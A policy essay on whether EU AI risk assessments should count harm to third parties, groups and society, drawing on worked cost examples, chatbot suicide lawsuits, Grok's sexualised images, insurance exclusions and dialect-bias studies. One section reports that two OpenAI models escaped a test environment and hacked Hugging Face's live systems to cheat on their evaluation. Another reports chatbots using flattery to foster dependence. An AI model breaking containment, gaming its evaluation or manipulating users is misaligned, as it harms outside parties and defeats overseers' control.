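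Suppose a chatbot misstates a tax rule, and 10 million people lose €40 each, or €400 million in total. Hardly anyone connects a slightly higher tax bill with a conversation months earlier, and a lawyer's letter would cost more than €40, so only 1% of the victims get their money back. Repaying them costs the company €4 million. Hiring tax experts to check the chatbot's answers would cost €20 million, so under a provider-centred scope the company is better off leaving the answers wrong.

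Finally, suppose a company worth €50 billion has a model with a 1% chance of causing €500 billion of damage, perhaps by disabling power grids. Everyone would notice the damage, and the courts would order full compensation, but the company could pay only a tenth of it. Safeguards would cost €2 billion.

| | Data breach | Wrong tax advice | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected harm to others | €2 million | €400 million | €5 billion |
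| Expected loss to the company | €1.8 million | €4 million | €500 million |
| Cost of prevention | €1 million | €20 million | €2 billion |
| Decision if only the company's loss counts | Prevent | Accept the risk | Accept the risk |
| Decision if harm to others counts | Prevent | Prevent | Prevent |
| Prevention costs at which the decisions differ | €1.8 million to €2 million | €4 million to €400 million | €500 million to €5 billion |

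In the case of the catastrophe, the company also has a reason to prefer measures that make the disaster less likely over measures that limit the damage. Halving the chance of the disaster would save the company €250 million on average. Halving the damage from €500 billion to €250 billion, for example with a faster way to shut the model down, would save it nothing, because it would still go bankrupt. Either measure would be worth €2.5 billion to everyone else.

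Competition can widen the gap further. Anthropic warned in its IPO filing that added safety testing could affect its competitive position, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). Suppose testing costs a company €100 million in staff and computing, and the delay shifts €900 million of profit to its rivals. The company loses €1 billion. Society loses the €100 million and whatever customers lose by waiting or buying a worse product, but most of the €900 million has only moved from one company to others.

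The size of q for AI companies matters most, but the formula doesn't give it. Real cases give a rough idea, but they probably make the companies' losses look closer to the harm than they usually are, because harm that nobody notices never becomes a case.

### Chatbots and self-harm

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI in August, and the company introduced parental controls at the end of September.

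More families have sued since. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* is about a mother who blames the chatbot's design for her daughter's death. In October 2026, the advocacy group Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits, one over the death of a 15-year-old. That same week, the attorneys general of eight states sued OpenAI, as Florida had done in June.

According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the states mainly accuse OpenAI of making false claims of safety. They say it sold a product that assisted with violence and suicide or failed to discourage them, gave dangerous medical advice and encouraged delusions. They also say it rushed out models with too little safety testing, although whistleblowers had pointed to the dangers. OpenAI has yet to answer most of these allegations in court, and it will be hard to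 prove that a chatbot caused a particular death.

These are about the best conditions for liability one could expect. The victims are identifiable, the harm is extremely serious, and the chat logs record the product's replies to them. But OpenAI's losses so far are probably mostly legal fees and bad publicity. The October suits were days old when Bernard and Hendrix wrote about them, and any damages may be years away. A company that discounts distant costs, or expects to be much richer by then, has less reason to act now.

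The number of suits is also small next to the number of people who might have been hurt. Tech Justice Law and its partners had filed about 16. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million users, that is 1.2 million people a week. Most of them would have been in danger even without ChatGPT, and it may well have helped some. But if its answers made matters worse for only one in 1,000, that would be 1,200 people in a week.

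Some of the alleged harm comes from features that also earn money. According to the states, OpenAI used flattery and imitated human emotion to keep people talking and make them dependent. Leone de Castris mentions AI systems that are technically sound and profitable but can cause addiction. The formula leaves out income from the harmful feature, but a company would weigh that income against its expected loss. If a warmer chatbot brought in €50 million and led to €10 million in claims, a provider-centred register would show a net gain of €40 million.

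The states' suits show that a company can suffer losses from a harm even if no victim sues. The harms they allege include bad tax advice and damage to people's critical thinking, which hardly any individual would sue over. An attorney general can add up losses like those in the invented tax case once someone has found them.

### Grok's sexualised images

Around the new year of 2026, users of the social network X asked its chatbot Grok to undress people in photographs, including children, and Grok did so. Researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate judged 65% of a sample of 20,000 images sexualised, out of 4.6 million Grok had produced, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. That implies about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, of which an estimated 23,000 showed children. The researchers used an AI tool to classify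 the sample. They couldn't separate altered photographs of real people from pictures Grok had made up, as Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* explains, so the number of real victims is uncertain.

On 9 January, xAI, the company behind Grok, limited the editing of existing images to paying users. Engadget commented that this turned the problem into a premium feature. Five days later, X restricted Grok's ability to undress real people. International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) suggests that the fix was incomplete, since an investigation still found explicit images on Grok in June.

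The company changed course within about two weeks, long before any court could have forced it to. This can be read as a success for self-interest, but the speed of the change also suggests that a basic safeguard was fairly cheap. If so, the company must have expected to lose even less without one, or nobody had worked out the expected loss. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports that, according to internal documents, Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. It also cites an outside estimate that Grok had 83.5 million monthly users in the last quarter of that year.

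The final cost to X and xAI is still unknown. The European Commission has not decided its investigation, and Ofcom, the British regulator, opened its own inquiry (The News International, *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content*, 2026). *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that in July the Labour MP Jess Asato asked the High Court to make xAI build permanent safeguards into Grok. Asato is a public figure who found out about the images of her. A woman whose colleague made such an image and showed it only to his friends might never know. Grok's images attracted attention largely because users posted them on a public website. The same images from a private app would have hurt many of the same people but cost the app's maker much less.

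### AI models that broke out of tests

In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped from a secure test environment. They used a flaw in another company's software to reach the internet and then, to cheat on their own evaluation, hacked into the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, called it the first documented case of an AI agent escaping a test and attacking another company's live systems. OpenAI confirmed the break-in within days.

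The victim was a technology company with engineers, access logs and lawyers, so it could detect and trace an intruder far more easily than Irena could discover a false sentence in a summary of her CV. In that respect the incident resembles the invented data breach. Apart from any compensation, the incident has also had legal and regulatory consequences for OpenAI. The eight states cite it in their complaints, Iowa added a separate claim about how OpenAI tests autonomous agents, and EU investigators are looking into such break-ins.

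But all of those costs came afterwards. Before the test, OpenAI had to weigh stricter isolation, which slows researchers down every day, against a kind of accident that had never been documented. A provider-centred assessment relies heavily on past claims and fines to estimate future ones, and a new kind of harm has none. The probability would be just as uncertain in an assessment of harm to others, but that assessment would at least have counted the damage to outside companies in full.

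A much worse escape would resemble the hypothetical catastrophe. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic told investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the same filing contains little about the risks to everyone else. This criticism is a little unfair to Anthropic, since a prospectus is supposed to inform investors, but it illustrates the limits of a risk register that counts only the company's losses. On such a register, human extinction can't rank above any other event that would make the shares worthless.

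### Insurers' exclusions

Insurance raises A, the most that a company can pay. In January 2026, American insurers got standard wording for excluding generative AI from general liability policies, according to *AI exclusions are spreading through commercial policies* (Recamara, 2026). The wording comes from ISO, a supplier of standard insurance forms owned by the data company Verisk, not the standards body in Geneva.

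Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, describes three versions of the AI exclusion. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which typically includes libel and invasion of privacy. Another removes cover only for personal and advertising injury. A third, narrower version for products and completed work removes cover for bodily injury and property damage. More insurers have asked state regulators for permission to use the exclusions, but Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write them, didn't know how many insurers had adopted them. Some may prefer to charge a higher premium for the risk. Saini (2026), in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*, reports that the chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh has warned that broad exclusions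 could cause "real confusion and uncertainty".

The effect of an insurer's exclusion depends on the size of the company. A large company that loses its cover has to pay its own claims, which should make it more careful. But suppose the recruitment firm has €2 million in assets and a €5 million policy, and its tool does €6 million of damage to applicants. With the policy, the firm can pay them in full. Without it, they get a third of what they are owed, and because the firm doesn't bear the other €4 million, it has less reason to prevent the damage.

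Even the largest AI companies have little insurance cover compared with the claims they may face. Insurance Journal (2025), citing the Financial Times, reported that OpenAI had secured up to $300 million in cover for emerging AI risks, although one person put the figure much lower. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds* reported that OpenAI was considering setting aside investors' money to cover lawsuits, and that Anthropic was using its own resources towards a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, five times OpenAI's reported cover. The settlement shows that a well-organised group of victims with a recognised legal right can make an AI company pay a great deal.

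### Could stronger liability close the gap?

Defenders of a provider-centred scope can accept all of this and still object to a wider duty. If q is too low, legislators can raise it by making group lawsuits easier, forcing companies to hand over their logs, or multiplying damages. If A is too low, they can make insurance compulsory. The company would then protect other people out of self-interest, and no official would have to approve its list of risks.

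Multiplying damages works well in the tax case. Since 1% of the victims recover their losses, a court could multiply the damages by 100, and the company would pay €400 million. Expecting to pay that, it would have hired the tax experts, though it sounds absurd for about 100,000 people to receive €4,000 each for a €40 loss. An attorney general or a group lawsuit that recovered just half of the original losses would cost the company €200 million, ten times the cost of prevention.

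Multiplying damages doesn't help with the catastrophe, because the company can't pay even the original amount. Compulsory insurance could help. At a fair price, insurance against a 1% annual chance of €500 billion in damages costs €5 billion a year. A company that could avoid this premium by spending €2 billion on safeguards would do so. If it couldn't afford either, it would have to give up the model, which is the right result if the model's benefits don't outweigh the risk.

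Shavell shows that compulsory insurance leads to the right amount of care if insurers can see how careful a company is and adjust the premium. If they can't, the company may take less care than it would without insurance. In his example, an electricity company worth $200 million has to buy a $1 billion policy for its nuclear plant. If the insurer can't tell how well the company trains its operators, better training won't reduce the premium, and the company may skimp on it. Without insurance, the company would have some reason to train them well, because an accident could wipe out its own $200 million.

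Insurers of AI are now closer to that bad case. They lack reliable incident data for predicting losses, according to EconoFact, and they would also have to judge how well a laboratory contains a new model. One flaw in a popular model could bring claims from thousands of customers at once, so an insurer can't count on good years with some clients to cover bad years with others. Anthropic warned in its filing that a catastrophe could exceed insurers' capacity or expertise, and OpenAI's reported $300 million in coverage is less than a thousandth of the damage in the invented case. Legislators could require a smaller policy, but then the cap would return at a higher level. They could also have the state insure the rest, but then taxpayers would pay for the risk and officials would decide how safe the company must be.

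Another option is to make a company pay only if it was negligent. Shavell finds that this gives poor companies a stronger incentive to take care than making them pay for every accident, because taking enough care frees them from liability. Suppose a measure costing €400 million would cut the chance of the catastrophe from 1% to 0.4%. If the company has to pay regardless of fault, the measure saves it 0.6% of €50 billion, or €300 million, so the company doesn't buy it. If the company has to pay only when negligent, and the law counts the measure as enough care, buying it removes the company's entire expected loss of €500 million, for a net gain of €100 million.

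But somebody has to decide what counts as proper care before a company can rely on it. Courts have almost no precedents for the most advanced models, so they would probably look at what regulators and standards require companies to assess. The strongest version of liability would therefore rely on the kind of duty it was meant to replace. Shavell suggests combining policies because each has defects. He notes that direct safety rules are only as good as the regulator's ability to write them, and that they don't stop companies from taking up activities that aren't worth the risk.

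### What liability would still miss

A damages multiplier has no effect unless at least one claim succeeds. Irena never learns that the summary accused her of misconduct, so the recruitment firm pays nothing whether the law sets damages at €1,000 or €1 million. Compulsory insurance wouldn't help her either, because insurers base premiums on the claims they expect, and they would expect none.

Other victims, such as speakers of a declining dialect, neighbours of manipulated voters, or job applicants whom most employers reject using the same tool, may know about the harm but have no legal claim. Legislators could create new rights to sue over some of these harms, but a court would then need the same evidence about groups and society that a company would need for a wider assessment.

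Liability also comes too late for the worst outcomes. Damages can deter a company only if it expects the courts, the victims and the company itself to exist after the harm, and none of them would survive the human extinction that Anthropic mentions to its investors.

A wider duty would not necessarily work. X already had one under the Digital Services Act when Grok produced its images. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok, and that one rated the spread of child abuse images a "low risk item". She thinks the EU may need to enforce its existing rules more than it needs new ones.

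The case closest to the invented tax example supports the same conclusion. On 3 December 2026, the Commission announced its preliminary view that Meta had failed to protect Facebook and Instagram users from scam advertisements, some of which used AI to impersonate public figures. Millions of these advertisements received billions of views in the EU, according to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026). Meta can still contest the findings, but the Commission says Meta had identified the risk, which stayed largely unchanged through four annual reports. Meta is also paid for the advertisements, so it has less to gain from removing them than its users do.

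A duty changes a company's calculation only through F, the fines and other losses from ignoring it. Suppose the company with the tax chatbot has a turnover of €2 billion. The AI Act's maximum fine for failing to look for such errors is 3% of that, or €60 million. The tax experts cost €20 million, and the company already expects to pay €4 million in compensation without them, so the fine has to add €16 million to its expected loss. The company will hire the experts only if it sees at least a 27% chance of the maximum fine. In July 2026, according to Stan, the EU unit that evaluates the most advanced models had 36 staff.

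## Can group and societal harms be assessed well enough to bind anyone?

Before a regulator can fine a company for a poor risk assessment, it has to show what a good one would have looked like. Opponents of a wide scope doubt that anyone can do this for harm to groups or to society. Suppose the law told the recruitment firm to keep its effect on public trust in hiring at an acceptable level. If the firm said the effect was small and an inspector said it was too large, neither could prove the other wrong, whereas with batteries that catch fire they could at least count the fires. The duty would be empty if the firm's judgment prevailed and arbitrary if the inspector's did.

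### Where "probability times severity" runs into trouble

Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) argue in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* that the three parts of the Act's definition of risk, "probability", "severity" and their "combination", can each mean several things, and that the choice of meaning can change the result.

A probability depends on how the assessor defines the event. If the recruitment tool falsely accuses about 30 of its 300,000 applicants a year, the chance that it falsely accuses any given applicant is 0.01%, but the chance that it falsely accuses at least one applicant that year is practically 100%. Both figures are correct, but a firm that wants to look safe will report the 0.01%.

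Many societal harms also have no base rate, meaning a record of how often similar things have happened. No country has spent 20 years hiring through a single model, so nobody can look up how often this puts people in the wrong jobs. An assessor who counts only observed cases would set the probability at zero, and Gasiola and colleagues warn that this method rewards a company for collecting little data. Bayesian statisticians instead start from an informed guess and update it with evidence. Their estimate would be above zero, but for now it would mostly reflect the guess.

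Different kinds of harm have no common unit of severity. Money works for property damage, and EU judges have awarded it for some breaches of rights. In one case, they ordered the Commission to pay €400 to a person whose data it had unlawfully sent outside the EU. But we can't work out from such an award how many of these transfers are as bad as one rigged election. In its 2021 study of the AI Act's likely effects, the Commission concluded that it couldn't express the impact on fundamental rights in money.

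The cause of a harm is often disputed too. Suppose a chatbot gives 300,000 supporters of one party the wrong polling date, and the party loses by 20,000 votes. If the error kept one in 100 of them from voting, the party lost 3,000 votes and would have been defeated anyway, but if it kept one in ten from voting, the party lost 30,000 votes and would otherwise have won. Investigators could use the chatbot's logs to count how many people received the wrong date, but not how many of them would otherwise have voted.

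Assessors usually combine probability and severity by multiplying them, so an extremely severe harm can look minor if it is improbable enough. Gasiola and colleagues think the AI Act puts severity first instead. For example, it bans the police from using live facial recognition in public places, with some exceptions, regardless of how probable the harm is in each case. On this approach, an assessor judges severity first and estimates probabilities only for harms that are severe enough.

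Assessing severity first saves effort and keeps assessors from overlooking a disaster because it is unlikely. But it works poorly for harms that accumulate. An assessor would dismiss the ten minutes each applicant spends rewriting a letter before multiplying that time by three million applicants.

Gasiola and colleagues conclude that quantifying risk is compatible with protecting rights, but not if companies choose the method. They call this danger "risk hacking" and suggest requiring companies to give estimates under several interpretations. The recruitment firm would then have to report both figures, 0.01% and 30 people.

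### Rating each right separately

A fundamental rights impact assessment doesn't need a common unit of harm because it never adds one right to another. The legal scholar Alessandro Mantelero wrote a version for researchers seeking EU funding. It has no legal force, but *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026) describes it as aligned with the AI Act.

The researchers first plan the assessment and identify the risks, working out what the system is for, whom it could affect and which rights are at stake. An annex gives examples from 35 articles of the EU Charter. They then analyse each right separately (Rijo, 2026, *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*). They consider how likely the harm is, how many people are exposed to it, how serious its effects are and how hard they are to reverse. They rate the risk to each right as low,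 medium, high or very high, with no numerical score and no average across rights. Finally, they look for ways to manage the risks.

For the recruitment tool, the assessment might look like this. The ratings are invented, and another assessor could reasonably change some of them.

| What the Charter protects | Possible harm | Likelihood | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-discrimination | Dialect writers get fewer interviews | Very high, because tests already show the gap | High, because people lose jobs and can't tell why |
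| Personal data | A summary invents a dismissal, as Irena's did | Medium, because it is rare but affects about 30 people a year | High, because the victims never learn of it |
| Children's rights | The tool undervalues 16-year-olds with short CVs | Medium | Medium, because most can apply again |
| Linguistic diversity | Speakers give up the dialect | Low while few employers use the tool | Very high, because a lost dialect rarely comes back |

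The last row lists a harm that a test of individual applications would miss. The firm can do little more than guess how likely it is, but it has to write the guess down, so a critic can challenge it later, for example by pointing out that half the country's employers have bought the tool.

Averaging the ratings would not mean much, because the levels have an order but no agreed distance between them. Suppose one tool's risks to three rights are very high, low and low, and another tool's are high, medium and medium. If low, medium, high and very high count as 1, 2, 3 and 4, the totals are 6 and 7, so the second tool looks worse. If they count as 1, 3, 9 and 27, because each level is much worse than the one below, the totals are 29 and 15, so the first tool looks worse.

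The method doesn't specify how much risk is too much. Two honest assessors may also disagree about whether a harm is medium or high, and few people have practice in making these assessments. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) reported that many people working on high-risk AI don't know how to assess these risks systematically, although the European Trade Union Confederation took the agency's interviews as evidence that companies can do this work. Companies have carried out data protection assessments for years, and these are supposed to cover other rights too, but according to Mantelero those rights get limited attention in practice.

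Article 27 of the AI Act will soon require some organisations to do such an assessment. These are public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and users of AI for credit scoring and some insurance, according to *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the IAACT* (2025), a report by the Spanish consumer federation CECU. A city council that used the recruitment tool to hire clerks would therefore have to assess it.

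On 16 November 2026, the Commission published a draft questionnaire for these organisations, developed with input from FRA. The public can comment until 15 January 2027, and the duty applies from 2 December 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*. The council would have to complete the final version before using the tool, send the results to the market surveillance authority and update its answers when circumstances change. The Commission plans to turn the questionnaire into an automated online tool.

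A standard form makes it easier for an authority to compare 500 councils, but also for a council to complete the form without thinking. *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)* (2025), by the European civil society organisation ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights (DIHR), calls the temptation to reduce the assessment to a checklist "inherently dangerous". Councils also have to rely on the firm for much of their evidence, because few could test the tool on thousands of letters themselves.

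### Measuring prejudice against a dialect

Group harm can be easier to measure than the difficulty of choosing units suggests, because an assessor can compare how a model treats two groups without assigning a monetary value to the harm. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) made this kind of comparison for African American English in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*.

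They used 2,019 tweets in the dialect and a translation of each into standard American English. They put each version into a prompt such as "A person who says ... tends to be" and measured the probability the model gave to continuations such as "intelligent" or "lazy". The prompts never mentioned race and the two versions had the same meaning, so any difference had to come from the dialect. A further set of tweets whose meanings didn't match gave broadly the same results.

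The researchers tested 12 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. GPT-4 linked speakers of the dialect most strongly with the adjectives "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". But when the researchers asked about African Americans openly, the top adjectives were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant". The models also matched speakers of the dialect with less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical trials where the only evidence was a text by the defendant, the models convicted 68.7% of dialect speakers and 62.1% of standard English speakers. When the defendant was guilty of first-degree murder, they chose the death penalty for 27.7% of dialect speakers and 22.8% of standard English speakers.

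Larger models processed the dialect better and showed less open prejudice but more hidden prejudice. Training with human feedback made the open stereotypes more favourable and had no clear effect on the hidden ones.

Those models are outdated, and courts don't decide cases on a single tweet, but newer experiments have found similar prejudice. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, tested 19 models between January and March 2026, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. He wrote 15 short self-introductions in both standard American English and the dialect, then asked the models yes-or-no questions about the writers. All 19 were less likely to call the dialect writer hireable, by about 30 percentage points on average, and the gap was statistically significant for 14 of them. The exact size of the gap is uncertain because he used only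 15 texts and produced the dialect versions from a list of grammatical features.

Törnberg also tested names, and all 19 models rated people with typically Black names as slightly *more* hireable than people with typically white ones. He suspects that developers have corrected the bias that auditors usually look for. An auditor who only swapped names would therefore miss a model's bias against the dialect.

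Evidence on model size is less complete, and Törnberg didn't test it. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) compared larger and smaller models from the same families. When the models had to link texts to personal traits, the larger model was more biased against the dialect in 18 of 20 significant comparisons. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (Oldenhof, Rosseel and colleagues, 2026) found that models link a Dutch street dialect with people from migrant families, much as Dutch people do, and reported stronger links in larger and newer models. None of these experiments covers the strongest models of late 2026, so a provider would have to test its own models.

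The amount of bias a test finds depends on its design. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, found more bias when a model rated the two versions together than when it rated them separately. For one model, DeepSeek-V3, the average effect rose by about half. A firm whose tool ranks applicants against each other could therefore underestimate the bias by testing one letter at a time. The direction of the bias can also vary with the task. Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, found that two small open models refused fewer requests when the instructions were in dialect.

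The recruitment firm could copy the basic design. Suppose it takes 1,000 letters, has native speakers write a dialect version of each, and runs both versions through the tool. The tool recommends 390 applicants in both versions, 170 only in the standard version and 30 only in the dialect version. If dialect made no difference, the 200 letters with different results should split about evenly, and chance would almost never produce a split of 170 to 30. The firm would know that dialect caused the gap, and it could read the 170 letters to find out which phrases had hurt the applicants.

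This method wouldn't reveal every unfair result. Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, point out that equally accurate models often disagree about the same person. They suggest training several such models and reporting how often the models disagree about each applicant, which would identify those whose result is close to arbitrary. But if every model marked down dialect writers, this would reveal no disagreement, so the firm would still need the paired letters.

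### What platforms have reported about society

For societal harm, the best available test is the Digital Services Act, which since 2023 has required very large platforms to assess their effects on rights, elections and public debate. ECNL's *Five Critical Lessons from Three Years of DSA Risk Assessments* (2026) reviews three rounds of reports from Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube, with a focus on fundamental rights.

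Each report is more than 100 pages long, but none explains which measurements the platform used to rate the severity and likelihood of each risk, or how much risk it considers acceptable. TikTok rated its remaining risk to fundamental rights as "Medium", without a separate rating for each right. Facebook described how its filters "can" remove harmless posts but didn't report how often they had. No platform covered all the rights in the Charter. Mantelero's method would have revealed at least the missing ratings.

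Platforms that gave figures didn't always explain them. TikTok claimed that its automated moderation was over 98% accurate, yet in half a year it received some 3 million complaints and restored about 1.3 million posts in response, or 43% as many. Both figures could be right if, for example, TikTok removed 100 million posts and 2% of the removals were mistakes. Those 2 million mistakes would be enough to account for all the restored posts, but TikTok left readers to work this out. X reported that authors appealed about 2% of one type of label and won 1% of those appeals, and concluded that the labels were about 99% accurate. That follows only if X judged the appeals correctly and was just as accurate with the labels that nobody appealed.

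The platforms' reports on elections and public debate were no better. Liberties and EPD's *From First to Second Iteration* (2026) found that they listed many countermeasures but gave no baselines, measurable results or comparison with what would have happened without them. It rated Meta "very weak" and Google and LinkedIn "weak" on whether outsiders could judge the countermeasures. The platforms mostly blamed bad actors, such as foreign governments spreading lies, and rarely examined whether their own feeds made the problem worse.

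ECNL, Liberties and EPD all campaign for stricter enforcement, and they could read only the public reports, but their findings still weaken the case for a wide duty. The reporting companies have far more data about their users than any model provider has about its customers' users, yet they have produced three rounds of reports that outsiders can't check.

The reports are weaker evidence that these harms *cannot* be assessed. According to *When Transparency Falls Short* (2026), regulators gave no guidance on method, and every platform studied, apart from Meta's two, chose its own approach. The European Board for Digital Services, which brings together national regulators, published an overview of the main risks but expressly declined to set benchmarks. Researchers have begun to develop methods. For example, *Click, Branch, Audit* (Sekwenz, Rebrean and colleagues, 2026) offers a decision tree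 that takes an assessor from the parts of a platform to the people and rights each part may affect.

The reports mostly lacked figures on both exposure and its effects, but only the effects are hard to measure. A platform can count how many people saw a false polling date, how many of them found it through the platform's recommendations and how long the post stayed up, but it can't count how many stayed at home as a result.

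### Catastrophes have no base rate either

Supporters of a wide scope can reply that the EU and California both require companies to manage the risk of a pandemic engineered with a chatbot's help, and few people call that duty meaningless even though nobody has a base rate for such an event. Gasiola and colleagues give AI-assisted bioweapons as an example of an event too rare or too new for anyone to measure its probability.

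The EU's Code of Practice uses capability tiers, which a tester can check without knowing how many people want to make a pathogen. The evidence for dialect bias is better, because a tester can observe the harmful behaviour directly and repeat the test thousands of times. If measurability determined which risks a duty covered, discrimination in hiring would have a stronger claim to be included than pandemics.

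The reply is less convincing for harms that people can't agree on, because a tester can't choose a good substitute for something nobody has defined. Everyone counts a death from an engineered virus as a harm, but voters disagree about what damages public debate and what is healthy argument.

Rough estimates are also more useful when the stakes are enormous. If a pandemic would kill a million people, expensive precautions make sense whether its probability is one in 1,000 or one in 10,000. If the harm is a slight fall in trust in employers, a tenfold error in the estimate could determine whether any precaution is worth its cost.

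### Matching the duty to the measurement

A legislator can choose among three kinds of duty, each of which needs better measurement than the one before. A *process duty* requires a company to look for a harm in a specified way and record what it finds. A *disclosure duty* requires it to give the figures to a regulator or the public. A *threshold* forbids it to go ahead if a figure is above a limit.

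| Harm | What an assessor can measure | Strongest duty this supports |
|---|---|---|
| False accusations in CV summaries | The error rate on test CVs | Threshold |
| Fewer interviews for dialect writers | The gap between paired letters | Threshold |
| An engineered pandemic | What the model can help someone do, but not how likely an attack is | Threshold for capabilities |
| Voters misled about the polling date | The error rate and the number of people reached, but not the votes lost | Threshold for errors, disclosure of reach |
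| Decline of a dialect | Use of the dialect over many years, with several possible causes | Process, and disclosure of the tool's market share |
| Damage to public debate | Parts of it, such as how often a feed promotes certain posts | Process, and disclosure of those parts |

The thresholds in the table apply to a model's behaviour, which the provider can change, and not to the state of society. A provider that kept its error rate for polling dates below the limit would meet its duty even if turnout fell, which answers much of the complaint about arbitrary enforcement. But measuring a gap of 14 percentage points between dialect and standard letters doesn't establish whether a gap of five would be acceptable.

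A process duty binds a company only if the company can fail to meet it. Almost any document would satisfy an instruction to "assess risks to civic discourse", which helps explain the platforms' reports. An instruction could instead require the provider to ask its model for the polling date 1,000 times in each of the EU's 24 official languages during the month before an election, and to publish the error rates. An inspector could check whether the provider had done this and could repeat the test, which would cost €240 at one cent per question.

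For that to work, the regulator has to define the event, the test and the sample before the company sees the results, or the company will have room for risk hacking. The regulator could also begin with disclosure and add limits later. If every provider published the same error rates for two or three elections, legislators would finally have a baseline and could set a threshold knowing what the best providers had already achieved.
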